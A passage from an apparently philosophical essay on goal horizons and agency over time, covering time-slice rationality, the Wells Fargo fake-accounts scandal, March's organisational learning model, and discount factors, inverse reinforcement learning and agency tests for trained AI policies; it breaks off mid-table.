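Hedden concludes that what someone ought to believe at a given time depends only on their state of mind at that time, and that their beliefs about their own past or future attitudes count no differently from their beliefs about other people's. Sarah Moss has defended a similar view. Hedden's paper is about belief, but his later book applies the idea more widely. In *Reasons without Humans*, Lenman quotes the book's claim that "All requirements of rationality are synchronic", meaning that each concerns a single moment. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, uses this view to question whether rational people must carry out their earlier plans. On this view, the woman who planned on the 120 and took the 100 would have made no mistake, since each choice fitted her preferences when she made it.

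In Hedden's best argument, a teletransporter in New York destroys a woman's body and builds exact copies in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is her. But if the Los Angeles copy learns something new, we can work out what that copy should believe without settling the question, because all we need is the copy's evidence. So what a person should rationally believe can't depend on whether she is the same person as someone earlier.

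Hedden considers the reply that psychological continuity could replace identity, since both copies inherit the woman's memories and beliefs. He objects that continuity comes in degrees, and that a link to an earlier person isn't evidence about anything else. The second objection is strong for beliefs but weaker for plans. If the woman in New York had written half a book, the copy in Los Angeles would have a reason to finish it unrelated to evidence, because the first half is worth little without the second.

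Michael Bratman argues that people have limited time to think, so they make plans that settle some questions in advance, and then rely on them. A person who reopened every question at every moment could not coordinate one day's actions with the next. Christine Korsgaard makes the stronger claim that a person must see themselves as one continuing agent to act at all, because most actions take time and someone has to complete them. If she is right, having a goal involves some concern to keep it. Whether goals involve such a concern is also a question about AI agents. *Reasons Without Persons*, a review of Hedden's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives the example of a bachelor's degree, which requires a stable commitment to a subject as well as a wish to graduate.

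A defender of Hedden can reply that this confuses how far ahead a goal lies with how long the agent lasts. A student at a single moment can want a degree four years away. The student a year later inherits the credits and the memory of the plan, and has even more reason to finish. Hedden argues that people who meet the requirements on belief at each moment will generally have coherent beliefs over time as a by-product. The student's persistence would likewise be a by-product of meeting the requirements on action at each moment.

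That works for the degree because the reasons to continue grow. Present bias is harder because the woman herself prefers the 100 on each evening when she has to choose. Strotz's two strategies treat her later self as another person, whom she can either bind or plan around. On Bratman's account, she may simply keep the plan, because she made it and expects to be glad afterwards that she kept it. Keeping it every time would leave her 240 better off over the year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the general problem as a series of choices that serves someone's concerns badly even though each choice seems to serve them well. A defender of the momentary view will ask whose concerns those are, since that evening she values the 100 above the 120.

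Ainslie's work suggests how she could hold out even using the evening's weights. Suppose she believes that if she gives in tonight, she will give in every month, and that if she resists, she will keep resisting. By resisting tonight she loses 100 − 84 = 16. Each later month in which she gets 120 instead of 100 is worth 0.7 × 20 = 14 to her now, so two such months outweigh the loss, and eleven are worth 154. She needs only a prediction about her future behaviour, which Hedden's view allows, and no special duty to her past self. The reasoning fails if she thinks she can make an exception tonight without affecting later months.

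Other critics argue that some requirements can't apply to a single moment. Hlobil (2015), in *There Are Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, points out that there are rules for reasoning, which is a change from one state of mind to another. Podgorski (2016) similarly argues that such rules govern mental processes. Defenders of Hedden's momentary view can accept these rules if their purpose is to produce good states of mind at each moment. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) proposes a requirement to fill in the details of partial plans. Someone who intends to go to Frankfurt but never books a ticket may do nothing wrong on any given day, if booking the next day would have worked as well. Defenders of the momentary view can fault the person on the last possible day to book, but this is harder if nobody knows which day that is.

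Altner (2021) defends stable intentions for cases in which a person can't calculate which option is better. If someone has no stronger reason to become a doctor than a violinist, either choice is acceptable at any moment. Someone who switched every month would never make an unacceptable choice but would never become either. The case for unity over time seems strongest to me here, because the mistake is visible only when the months are considered together.

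Even an observer who accepts Hedden's view needs a long record, because one choice shows too little about what someone wants at the time. The observer has to combine evidence from many moments, which is reliable only if the person wanted much the same thing at each. In the savings example, this means grouping the choices by how far off the reward was. The twelve plans then show a consistent preference for the 120, and the twelve evenings show an equally consistent preference for the 100.

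## A company: Wells Fargo and its sales targets

A company's record combines the decisions of thousands of people, far more than a household's receipts do, and a goal that fits the record may belong to none of them. Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, set sales targets that its staff met partly by opening accounts customers had not asked for. The sales strategy was meant to expand the bank, but it led a regulator to bar the bank from growing. Investigators documented the case in detail, so we can compare the goals that different time windows suggest.

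From 1998 the bank concentrated on selling more products to existing customers, or cross-selling. It told investors that this was the "cornerstone" of its business model, according to the US Department of Justice's 2020 *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, in which the bank admitted the facts of the case. It regularly published the average number of products per household, and some executives' pay depended partly on growth in that number.

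The Community Bank, the division that ran the branches and brought in more than half of the company's revenue, turned the strategy into annual sales plans. Its leaders raised the targets nearly every year until 2013. According to the independent directors' *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), people in the bank called these "50/50 plans" because the leaders expected only half the regions to meet them. Daily reports ranked managers against one another. In the first quarter of 2012, a banker who averaged about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a $250 bonus for the quarter, and one who averaged 13 could earn $800, or roughly a dollar a sale over about 60 working days. Employees who lost their jobs for misconduct seldom mentioned bonuses and often mentioned pressure from managers. Their accounts may be partly self-serving, but they are consistent with how small the bonuses were.

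### How staff met the targets

Thousands of employees cheated, which people inside the bank called "gaming". They forged signatures, activated debit cards that nobody had ordered, and replaced customers' contact details so that customers would not find out. Others talked customers and relatives into opening accounts they would never use, and one branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts.

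The bank tried to discourage empty accounts by giving credit only for those that received a deposit, which one employee said had to be $100. Some employees then moved money from a customer's existing account into the new one for long enough to qualify. By the test of persistence, this is good evidence that the staff were pursuing the sales count, because they found another way to reach it when the first was blocked.

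The best-known figures come from the *Consent Order* (2016) of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator. It reports that the bank, in its own analysis of May 2011 to July 2015, identified 1,534,280 deposit accounts and 565,443 credit-card applications that customers may not have authorised. Dodd Frank Update's *OCC terminates 2016 Wells Fargo consent order over illegal sales practices* (2024) gives a later count of more than 3 million accounts. The bank dismissed roughly 5,300 employees between 2011 and 2016.

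In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million in fines. According to the law firm Goodwin (2016), $100 million was for the CFPB, $35 million for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, and $50 million for Los Angeles. In 2020 the bank paid another $3 billion, including $500 million for harmed investors, to settle criminal and civil investigations, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

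### One quarter, fifteen years and the whole period

Over a single quarter, Wells Fargo's record fits the goal of making many sales much better than the goal of making a profit. The 2.1 million suspect accounts brought in about $2.4 million in fees, or little more than a dollar each. The directors concluded that low-quality accounts cost the bank money.

A quarter is also too short to show whether customers used what they had bought. The bank usually closed an unfunded current or savings account within 90 days, but an unused debit card could stay in the published number for up to four years. Someone with only one quarter's figures would count used and unused cards alike as successes.

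From 1998 to 2013, the record fits the goal of increasing the number of products per household. The Community Bank's leaders kept pursuing that goal when conditions changed. During 2013, as sales became harder, they started including accounts for sending money abroad in the published number and did not tell investors. The number rose by 0.11 that year, with 0.04 coming from the new category and the rest from accounts that had been inactive for at least a year. By then the leaders were aiming more to raise the published number than to increase the number of products customers used.

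The earlier growth was not fake. When consultants working for the directors recalculated the number without the unfunded accounts, suspect deposit accounts and suspect credit cards, it fell by at most 0.04 in any quarter, and in late 2013 it stood at 6.16. Idle accounts had a larger effect, and the division's leaders recognised that up to 10 per cent of the accounts in the number had gone unused for a year.

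The plans also became harder to meet, because each year's target started from the previous year's sales, including the worthless ones. Suppose a branch's customers want 100 new accounts a year and the plan rises by 10 per cent a year from that level. The branch has to open 10 accounts that nobody wants in the first year and 61 in the fifth. A manager who fills the gap with worthless accounts meets the plan every year, and no single year's figures show that the plan has risen above what customers want.

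Over the whole period, the strategy undermined itself. The bank's shares lost about $7.8 billion in value in three drops after the 2016 settlements. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, which was $1.95 trillion in assets according to Reuters' *Wells Fargo’s long road to lifting $1.95 trillion asset cap* (2025). In its announcement, *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), the Federal Reserve criticised a strategy that put growth first without managing the main risks.

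The verdict changes again if the record extends to 2026. The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the limit in June 2025, after more than seven years, and the Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of its order the following March. Wells Fargo (2026) reported about $2.1 trillion in assets that day. An observer could now describe the penalties as a perturbation after which the bank returned to growth. That seems too generous, because the penalties were a response to the bank's own conduct, and the bank had to change how it managed risk before it could grow again.

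### Three ways to read the long record

The company may have had a short goal horizon and so gave little weight to damage five or ten years ahead. It may have had a long horizon and misjudged the effects of its sales targets. Or the company itself may have had no goal, and only its branches, divisions and executives did.

There is some direct evidence of a short horizon. Every January, the Community Bank ran a sales campaign that produced many low-quality accounts. One witness said that Carrie Tolstedt, the head of the division, was "scared to death" that ending it would hurt the whole year's sales. In October 2012, when a risk officer asked why the division was preparing a plan it knew it could not meet, a colleague blamed pressure from the cross-selling number.

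However, the executives also had a personal reason to care about later years, because they held shares they had not yet fully earned. When the scandal broke, Tolstedt forfeited $19 million of these shares, and the chief executive, John Stumpf, forfeited about $41 million. Holding such shares rules out a horizon of one quarter but not one of three years, since the holder could still want to keep the price up for only a few more years.

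Other evidence suggests misjudgement. In 2013 Stumpf and other executives learned that the division was dismissing about 1 per cent of its staff a year for breaking sales rules. They took this as good news because it seemed to show that nearly everyone behaved well. They overlooked the employees the bank had not caught, and that the total kept growing because it dismissed different people each year. Many witnesses said the division's head of planning thought it acceptable to sell ten low-quality accounts to get one good one. That trade makes sense only to someone who expects the good account to pay off over several years.

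But ignorance is a poor explanation for the whole period, because warnings came early. Internal investigators counted 63 cases of gaming in 2000 and projected 680 for 2004. Lincoln Daily News (2017) reports that they recommended ending sales goals in 2004 and that the bank took no action. That year, Tolstedt wrote to Stumpf that paying bankers for daily sales alone was "asking for trouble". Her division later kept the number of dismissals from the board. This could mean its leaders knew how bad the figures would look, although the directors thought the leaders probably wanted to deal with the problem on their own terms.

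The idea that only the bank's parts had goals is based on how the bank worked. Managers followed the motto "run it like you own it", and head office deferred to them. Personnel staff, lawyers and auditors each dealt with individual complaints, and nobody examined them together. The board learned only in September 2016 that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people.

The time the company took to adapt supports this reading. The sales goals lasted another twelve years after the investigators' recommendation, but the bank announced their end only five days after the settlements of 8 September 2016. Evidently it could act as a single organisation once its board had the figures and the bank had been fined. For most of the period, though, nobody with authority over the whole bank was comparing the income from the targets with their eventual cost. This explains the delay better than a short horizon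 or a misjudgement at the top. It does not settle what the Community Bank's own leaders were trying to achieve, since they could have resisted change either because they had a short horizon or because they were wrong about the future.

### March's model of learning in organisations

A company can damage its own future even if everyone in it is trying to learn the truth, as James March showed in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). He used "exploitation" to mean refining what an organisation already does and "exploration" to mean searching for something better. Exploitation usually brings results sooner and more reliably, so an organisation that repeats whatever has worked tends to explore less and less.

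March's simulation has a world with 30 features, each of which is either 1 or −1. Fifty people start with random beliefs about each feature, and a belief can also be 0, meaning no opinion. The organisation has a "code", a set of shared beliefs that starts with no opinions at all. In each round, two kinds of learning take place:

- People learn from the code. Wherever the code has an opinion that differs from a person's, the person adopts it with probability p₁.
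- The code learns from the people who are right about more features than it is. If most of them disagree with the code about a feature, it adopts their view with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ, where k is the number who disagree minus the number who don't.

The rounds continue until the people and the code agree on everything, after which nothing can change. March found that the final level of knowledge was higher when people learned slowly from the code, especially if the code learned quickly from them.

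Fast learning has an early advantage. Suppose the code contains a belief about every feature and 60 per cent of those beliefs are correct, while people are right about a third of the features. After one round, people are right about 57 per cent of the features if p₁ is 0.9, but only 36 per cent if p₁ is 0.1.

The later harm arises because the code can learn only from people who disagree with it. Suppose the code is wrong about one feature. Of the eleven people whose beliefs are more accurate overall than the code's, eight have the right answer and three share its mistake. With p₂ at 0.1, the code has a 41 per cent chance of being corrected in that round. If it isn't corrected and p₁ is 0.9, on average fewer than one of the eight still has the right answer in the next round, so the majority is gone and the mistake is probably permanent. If p₁ is 0.1, about seven still have the right answer,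 and the code has about a 27 per cent chance of being corrected in the next round.

Nobody in the simulation has a goal horizon of any length. An observer would judge the fast-learning organisation better at finding the truth after watching only the first few rounds, but worse after seeing the final state. So when an organisation's record shows it undermining its own later results, that isn't enough to show that anyone preferred the near future.

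Wells Fargo fits the model in one respect. When regional leaders said the sales targets were producing worthless accounts, the Community Bank's leaders treated the complaints as bargaining for lower targets. In the model's terms, people had to learn from the code, which hardly learned from them. This may also be why high staff turnover didn't help. March found that some turnover improves a fast-learning organisation, because newcomers bring different beliefs. The Community Bank lost at least 30 per cent of its staff in every twelve-month period between 2011 and 2015, but it promoted people largely for their sales.

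In another respect the bank was worse off than March's organisation, whose code always learns from people who know more. The Community Bank chose whom to copy by sales rank. The Arizona region rose from last place to first within two years under its regional head, and Tolstedt sent other regional leaders to study her methods. Several witnesses said these included encouraging staff to sell customers duplicate accounts they did not need. March's simulation has no false measure of success, so it can explain how an organisation stops correcting its mistakes but not how it comes to copy the wrong people.

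### How common the pattern is

John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed about 400 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). To meet an earnings target, 80 per cent said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance, and about 55 per cent said they would delay a new project even if the company lost a little value as a result. To make earnings smoother, 78 per cent said they would give up some value, though most of them would give up only a small amount.

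These answers are about what executives would do, not what they did. They also don't establish that executives have a short goal horizon. Many feared that investors would punish a missed target severely, and someone who cares about the company's next twenty years might also give up a little value to avoid that. The survey is better evidence that investors judge companies over a short time window, and that executives know it.

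Later studies of actual behaviour have produced conflicting results. John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist (2015) compared American companies listed on the stock market with similar private ones, and found that the listed companies invested less and responded less to new opportunities. But Naomi Feldman and colleagues (2021) used tax returns and found that listed companies invested more, particularly in research. Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen (2017) avoided that comparison, and found that investment grew more slowly when chief executives would soon be free to sell more of their shares. This is harder to explain unless at least the executives were focused on the short term.

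In *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, Steven Kaplan (2018) argues that short-termism is not widespread. He points out that critics have made the charge since about 1980, and that if they had been right, corporate profits should have suffered by now, but profits have been high. This is a fair test of the claim that most companies sacrifice their future, but a weak one for any single company, because total profits can rise while some companies ruin themselves and others take their customers.

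Madeleine Daepp and colleagues (2015) looked at a longer timescale in *The Mortality of Companies*, studying more than 25,000 listed North American companies between 1950 and 2009. About half of any group disappeared from the record within 10.5 years, a risk of about 6.4 per cent a year. That risk did not depend on a company's age, just as the chance that Kramers' particle leaves its well does not depend on how long it has been there.

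The result counts against the simplest version of March's argument, because older companies would be at greater risk if exploitation steadily wore companies out. It doesn't rule out the mechanism, since older companies may become more rigid but also build up reserves that protect them. A disappearance also isn't always a failure, as many of the companies merged or were taken over, and their owners may have done well.

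The same figure affects what counts as a short horizon. A company with a 6.4 per cent chance of disappearing each year has about a 52 per cent chance of surviving ten years. Even perfectly patient managers, if they care only about results while the company exists, have reason to give results in year ten about half the weight of today's. Because the risk is constant, it works like a constant discount factor, so by Strotz's result it gives the managers no reason to abandon their plans later.

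### Hindsight

The forester who plants oaks still has a fifty-year goal if disease kills the trees after thirty. Similarly, the fines of 2016 and 2020 don't show that Wells Fargo's leaders ignored the long run in 2010, and a good outcome would have been equally weak evidence that they cared about it. If Los Angeles newspapers had not reported the practices in 2013, the bank might have quietly reduced its targets, and the same decisions would now look like patient investment in customer relationships.

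People also find it hard to ignore an outcome once they know it. *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (Baruch Fischhoff, 1975) reports an experiment in which people read about a little-known historical event and estimated how likely various outcomes had been. Those told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it as more likely than those who had not been told.

The main sources on Wells Fargo were all written after the scandal to establish who was responsible. The directors' lawyers searched more than 35 million documents, and a collection of that size will contain warnings about many things, including some that never happened. Before the scandal, investors praised the bank for its cross-selling. Messages written before 2013 are better evidence of what people expected than the interviews they gave afterwards, but the investigators still chose which messages to quote.

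### Evidence that could separate the readings

The three readings make different predictions about what people inside the bank expected and what would have changed their behaviour.

| Reading | Forecasts made at the time | Effect of a warning that leaders believed | Effect of tying leaders' pay to results ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company had a short horizon | Later losses, which leaders accepted | Little change in the targets | Lower targets |
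| It had a long horizon and misjudged | Later gains | Lower targets | Little change |
| Only its parts had goals | None for the company as a whole | Change only where the person warned had authority | Change only in the parts those leaders ran |

Events at the bank resembled some of these tests. The regional leaders' objections in 2012 were warnings, and the Community Bank lowered its targets slightly for 2013. But its leaders did not fully believe the warnings, so their weak response could reflect either a short horizon or a misjudgement. The 2016 settlements both gave the board new information and imposed an immediate cost, so it is unclear which of the two led the bank to end its sales goals quickly.

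The most useful evidence would be a forecast from about 2010 that compared keeping the targets with lowering them, over ten years and for the whole bank. If the leaders kept the targets despite a forecast that this would cause heavy losses, they had a short horizon, whereas if the forecast predicted gains, they were mistaken. In emails from late 2012 that investigators quote, executives argue about the sales plan for 2013. If no one made a longer-term comparison, that would support the view that only the parts of the bank had goals, although leaders with a short horizon might not have asked for one either. Records of the same leaders' other decisions could then help, such as whether they paid for training or computer systems that would take many years to repay their cost.

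## A trained policy with fixed weights

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts an AI policy so that it collects more reward. Developers usually write down how far ahead the program should count rewards, because it needs that number for training, whereas nobody wrote down how far ahead Wells Fargo's leaders were looking. If the policy is a neural network, the program adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how the network turns observations into actions. After training, developers often leave the weights fixed and put the policy to use.

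The number is the discount factor, γ. As with the person with the constant factor, a reward k steps away counts for γᵏ of its full value. At γ = 0.9, a reward keeps 35 per cent of its value when it is ten steps away and about half a per cent when it is fifty steps away. The weights on all the steps add up to 1/(1−γ), which researchers call the effective horizon. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. Rewards beyond the effective horizon still carry a little over a third of the total weight.

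A step can last any length of time. At γ = 0.99, a policy that acts once a minute has an effective horizon of 100 minutes, and one that acts once a second has an effective horizon of 100 seconds.

### Emptying a stock or sustaining it

Suppose a policy manages a pond that holds 100 units of fish. At each step it can take all 100, which ends the supply, or take 5, which grow back before the next step. The reward is the number of units taken. With a discount factor of γ, taking 5 at every step gives a total discounted reward of 5/(1−γ), and emptying the pond at the first step gives 100.

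| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Value of sustaining | Value of emptying | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 50 | 100 | Empty the pond |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 100 | 100 | Either |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 500 | 100 | Sustain the stock |

Taking 5 for a while and then emptying the pond doesn't improve on this, because the value of such a plan is a weighted average of the two values in the same row and can't exceed the larger one.

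An observer who adds up the catches without discounting gets a similar result. After 10 steps, the emptying policy has earned 100 and the sustaining policy 50. Both have earned 100 after 20 steps, and after 1,000 steps the emptying policy still has 100 while the sustaining policy has 5,000. The tie at 20 steps matches the tie in training at an effective horizon of 20 steps, because the discounted value of a steady income equals its undiscounted total over 1/(1−γ) steps.

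Someone with the 1,000-step record would call the emptying policy self-undermining, since it destroyed a supply that would have yielded 4,900 more units. At γ = 0.9, though, emptying the pond is what training rewarded. A policy trained at γ = 0.99 might also empty the pond if it had done so at the start of every training episode, because its training would never have included the stock growing back. These two cases resemble the short horizon and the misjudgement at Wells Fargo, but here a developer can look up γ to see which horizon training used.

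Episode length also limits the horizon, because rewards after the end of an episode don't affect training. Suppose the program refills the pond after a set number of steps. Suppose also that the policy cannot see the clock and always takes the same amount from a full pond. Emptying the pond is then better in any episode of 22 steps or fewer, even at γ = 0.99.

A policy that observes the time step can do better. At γ = 0.99, its best plan for a 1,000-step episode is to take 5 fish per step for 999 steps and all 100 on the last step, because fish left in the pond after that add nothing to its return. A record of only the first 999 steps would show a policy that sustains the stock. Training also gives little indication of what the policy would do past step 1,000.

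The γ used in training may not match how far ahead the developers care about results. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) trained simple policies to collect 40 items scattered over a grid. They tried ten values of γ and judged the results mainly by total undiscounted reward. An effective horizon of about 16 steps worked best when the items lay close together, and about 32 steps when they were more spread out, although the task allowed up to 5,000 steps. A short horizon probably works there because picking up a nearby item doesn't destroy the others, whereas in the pond a policy with a 16-step horizon would take everything at once.

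### Working backwards from behaviour to reward

An outsider who doesn't know γ can try to infer it from the policy's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer the reward behind observed behaviour.

If the policy empties the pond and the observer knows the reward is the number of fish caught, the observer can infer that γ is at most 0.95. But suppose each harvest costs 4.5 units in fuel. Taking 5 fish then earns only 0.5 a step, which is worth 50 at γ = 0.99, while emptying the pond earns 95.5. A patient policy would therefore empty the pond when fuel is included in the reward, just as an impatient one would when it isn't.

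Even an observer who knows the reward exactly may not be able to tell how far ahead a policy looks. In an example from Samiei and colleagues, a policy can take 10 points at once or follow a path that yields nothing, then 50 points, then a loss of 50. Taking the 10 points is better if the discount factor γ is below about 0.28 or above about 0.72, and the path is better in between. An observer who saw the policy take the 10 points couldn't tell whether it ignored the later 50 points or took account of the loss that followed them.

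Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that the difficulty is general. They studied policies that choose partly at random, with better actions more likely. For any such policy and any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, some reward makes the policy optimal. The observer can even choose a value for each state freely and then calculate the reward that fits:

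reward for an action = ln(probability of the action) + value of current state − γ · expected value of next state

This version of the formula sets the randomness parameter to 1. Suppose a policy empties a full pond in 9 of 10 trials and takes 5 in the other. If we value a full pond at 10 and an empty one at 0, the formula gives these rewards.

| Assumed discount factor | Reward for taking all 100 | Reward for taking 5 |
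|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 7.7 |
| 0.9 | 9.9 | −1.3 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | −2.2 |

Every row produces the same behaviour. In the top row, the policy ignores the future and gets slightly more reward from a large catch than from a small one. In the bottom row, it gives the future nearly full weight, but small catches have a negative reward. The observer can't tell these explanations apart because the policy's choices depend only on the combined value of what an action earns now and what it leaves for later.

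A longer record of the policy's actions doesn't help identify the rewards, because they remain ambiguous even if the observer knows the exact probability of every action in every state, as Cao and colleagues assume. With n states and k actions, the observer has to find nk rewards from only n(k−1) independent probabilities, which leaves n degrees of freedom.

Economists met the same problem earlier. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) credits Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with showing that choices alone don't reveal the discount factor. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) extends this result to people like the woman who gave every delayed reward a weight of 0.7. An observer needs further data or assumptions to find how strongly she favours the present and how fast she discounts after that.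 Once the observer knows both, only one utility function fits her choices.

Observers often avoid the problem by assuming a value for γ. But *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that, for a wide class of methods, any error in γ, however small, can make the inferred reward far from correct.

In the pond example, suppose a policy sustains the stock, and an observer who assumes γ = 0.99 infers a reward of −9,900 for emptying the pond and −95 for taking 5. These rewards fit the behaviour because taking 5 at every step is worth −9,500, which is better than −9,900. But if the true γ is 0.991, taking 5 at every step is worth about −10,556, and the inferred rewards favour emptying the pond. An even smaller error in γ would have the same effect if the inferred rewards were further from zero.

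Errors about how randomly a policy acts are less serious. The same paper finds that one standard model is robust to any such error. But *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports the same fragility for errors about how the environment responds to actions.

### Evidence that narrows the choice

Observing behaviour under different conditions can help where a longer record can't. Cao and colleagues proved that two policies with the same reward but different, known discount factors usually determine the reward up to an added constant. The pond meets their condition. If an empty pond has a reward of zero, only the rewards for the two actions are unknown, and each policy's odds of choosing one action over the other give one equation, so the two policies give two equations. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse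 Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact conditions under which this works.

The method depends on knowing both discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tried to infer them along with the reward. In a small test problem with two expert policies, the researchers tried pairs of discount factors in steps of 0.01, and for every pair they found a reward that fitted both policies. About 40 per cent of those rewards led to large errors on new tasks. With more experts, they found a fitting reward only for the true discount factors.

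Other methods rely on assumptions about the reward. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) restricts the shape of the payoff function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) allows people to plan further ahead in some situations than in others, but assumes that they seek the same reward throughout. That assumption may well be reasonable within one short task, but over months, whether the reward stays the same might be what an observer is trying to establish.

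*Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* suggests looking for something that changes the future but not the present. In the pond, this could be a chance h that the remaining fish die between steps. This doesn't affect today's catch, but it reduces the value of sustaining the stock to 5/(1−γ(1−h)). Emptying the pond becomes the better choice once h passes about 4 per cent if γ = 0.99, or about 1 per cent if γ = 0.96. An observer who knew the rewards could raise h until the policy switched and then calculate γ.

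This assumes that the policy responds to the risk. A policy with fixed weights that observes only the number of fish will keep taking 5 fish whatever the value of h. To find the switching point, a developer would have to retrain the policy for each value of h.

### Whether a frozen policy is an agent

The need to retrain a policy before it responds is also central to how Kenton and colleagues define agents, which is as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. They object to definitions based only on what a system actually does, because a rock that happens to fit a pipe would then seem to have the goal of blocking it. The rock isn't an agent under their definition because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

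McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that every policy that never acts at random is the single best policy for some combination of goal and environment, and usually for many. This is a reason to doubt tests based on behaviour alone. They also show that a policy optimal at one step is still optimal at the next, but for a different combination, so even a perfectly consistent policy may fit a different goal if observation starts later.

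Kenton and colleagues test for agency by changing how the world works and seeing whether the behaviour changes. In their main example, a mouse in the middle of three squares chooses to go left or right. Ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. If they usually put the cheese on the left instead, a mouse that can learn from repeated trials will start going left.

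Most trained policies fail this test once their weights are fixed. Suppose the pond policy presses a left button to take 5 and a right button to take everything, and an engineer swaps the wires. The policy still presses the left button and empties the pond. If the developers retrained it, it would learn to press the right button instead. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the policy together with its training process is an agent, but the learned policy alone generally is not.

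They present this as a question of whether to include the process that created the policy. We can also treat it as a question of adaptation time. If developers retrain the policy every month, the system doesn't respond to the swapped wires in a one-week record but does in a record of several months.

This reading is limited because the process that adapted may have finished. If the developers have closed their company, nobody will retrain the policy, and no later record will show adaptation. Different wiring would have produced a different policy during training, so an observer who wants evidence of adaptation needs a record that begins before training ended.

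### Policies that adapt without new weights

Some policies can change their behavior during a run while their weights stay the same. Suppose a policy visits a row of ponds, spending 100 steps at each, and remembers what happened at earlier ones. Its developers trained it on many runs with the wires connected in different ways. If the left button unexpectedly empties the first pond, the policy presses the right button at the second. Language models can do something similar when their input still includes the text of their earlier attempts, or when they have access to notes saved from previous runs.

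Whether this policy passes Kenton and colleagues' test depends on what counts as an episode. In their explanation, the mouse changes its decision rule between episodes but cannot change it during one. If each pond is an episode, the policy's rule for choosing a button has changed between episodes, so the policy passes. If the whole run is one episode, the rule covers every possible history of ponds and buttons, and it does not change. Abel and colleagues found the same ambiguity in calling a policy adaptive.

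It seems better to count the policy as adapting here, since it switched buttons because their effects had changed. But a claim that it adapts should specify the adaptation time (here, one pond) and the kind of change. A policy trained only on swapped wires might not respond sensibly if the buttons stopped working.

The length of the record matters again if the developers clear the policy's memory after each run. The policy appears fixed at a single pond, but over a run it corrects its mistake. Over many runs with the same swapped wires, it empties the first pond every time and never learns not to.

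### Learning after deployment

Developers can also keep changing the weights while the policy is in use. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should do this more often. They call the usual practice "train-then-fix". One of their examples is TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned by playing against itself, but its weights stayed fixed in competition. By Kenton and colleagues' test, a program trained this way would probably not be an agent during a match, even if it played well.

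Behdin and colleagues think that a policy should keep learning if it still receives a measure of its success and the world is too complex for it to have learned everything in training. Their clearest example is Cursor Tab, which suggests code as programmers type and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Its developers collect users' responses, update the model and release it every 1.5 to 2 hours. One updated model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

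A programmer who uses Cursor Tab for an hour may therefore encounter only one fixed policy, while a full day's record covers 12 to 16 update cycles. Adaptation could take longer than two hours, because one update may change the model only slightly. It also depends on Cursor's staff and computers, so the system that adapts includes more than the policy the programmer uses.

Cursor Tab also shows that adaptation time and goal horizon can differ widely. The system keeps adapting for months, but its goal horizon is one suggestion because its training reward covers a single step. The pond policy trained at γ = 0.99 has an effective horizon of 100 steps but doesn't adapt once its weights are fixed.

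Looking ahead matters more in Lyft's system for matching drivers with passengers, because each match moves a driver and so affects which matches are possible next. In 2021 the company began using a version that learned from the results of its matches, and reported more than $30 million a year in additional revenue. Behdin and colleagues chose their cases to support their argument, so these successes don't show how often continual learning works.

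They also point out that developers may change the reward after deployment, for example when regulations change. Over a long enough record, the policy then moves towards a new target, much as the room's temperature followed the thermostat's dial. An observer who knew only the original reward might mistake this change for a failure to pursue that reward.

### A score for goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness. The score measures how much better we can predict a policy's actions by assuming it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random.

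The calculation starts with a candidate utility function. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, it finds the most random policy that achieves it. These policies range from pursuing the goal perfectly to avoiding it perfectly, with no other regularities in their behaviour. The calculation then selects the one that best predicts the actual policy's actions. The score is the selected policy's accuracy, measured as the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the actions taken, minus the accuracy of a random guess.

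MacDermott and colleagues also give the example of a mouse that can see whether some cheese is on its left or its right. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best imaginary policy predicts every move, and the score is ln 2, or 0.69. If it goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the score is 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores zero.

Suppose a policy in the pond example decides once, at the start, whether to empty the pond or sustain it throughout. The candidate utility is the total catch over a number of steps that the observer must choose. The table gives the score of a policy that empties the pond.

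| Steps the utility counts | Catch from emptying | Catch from sustaining | Score | Score with a sign |
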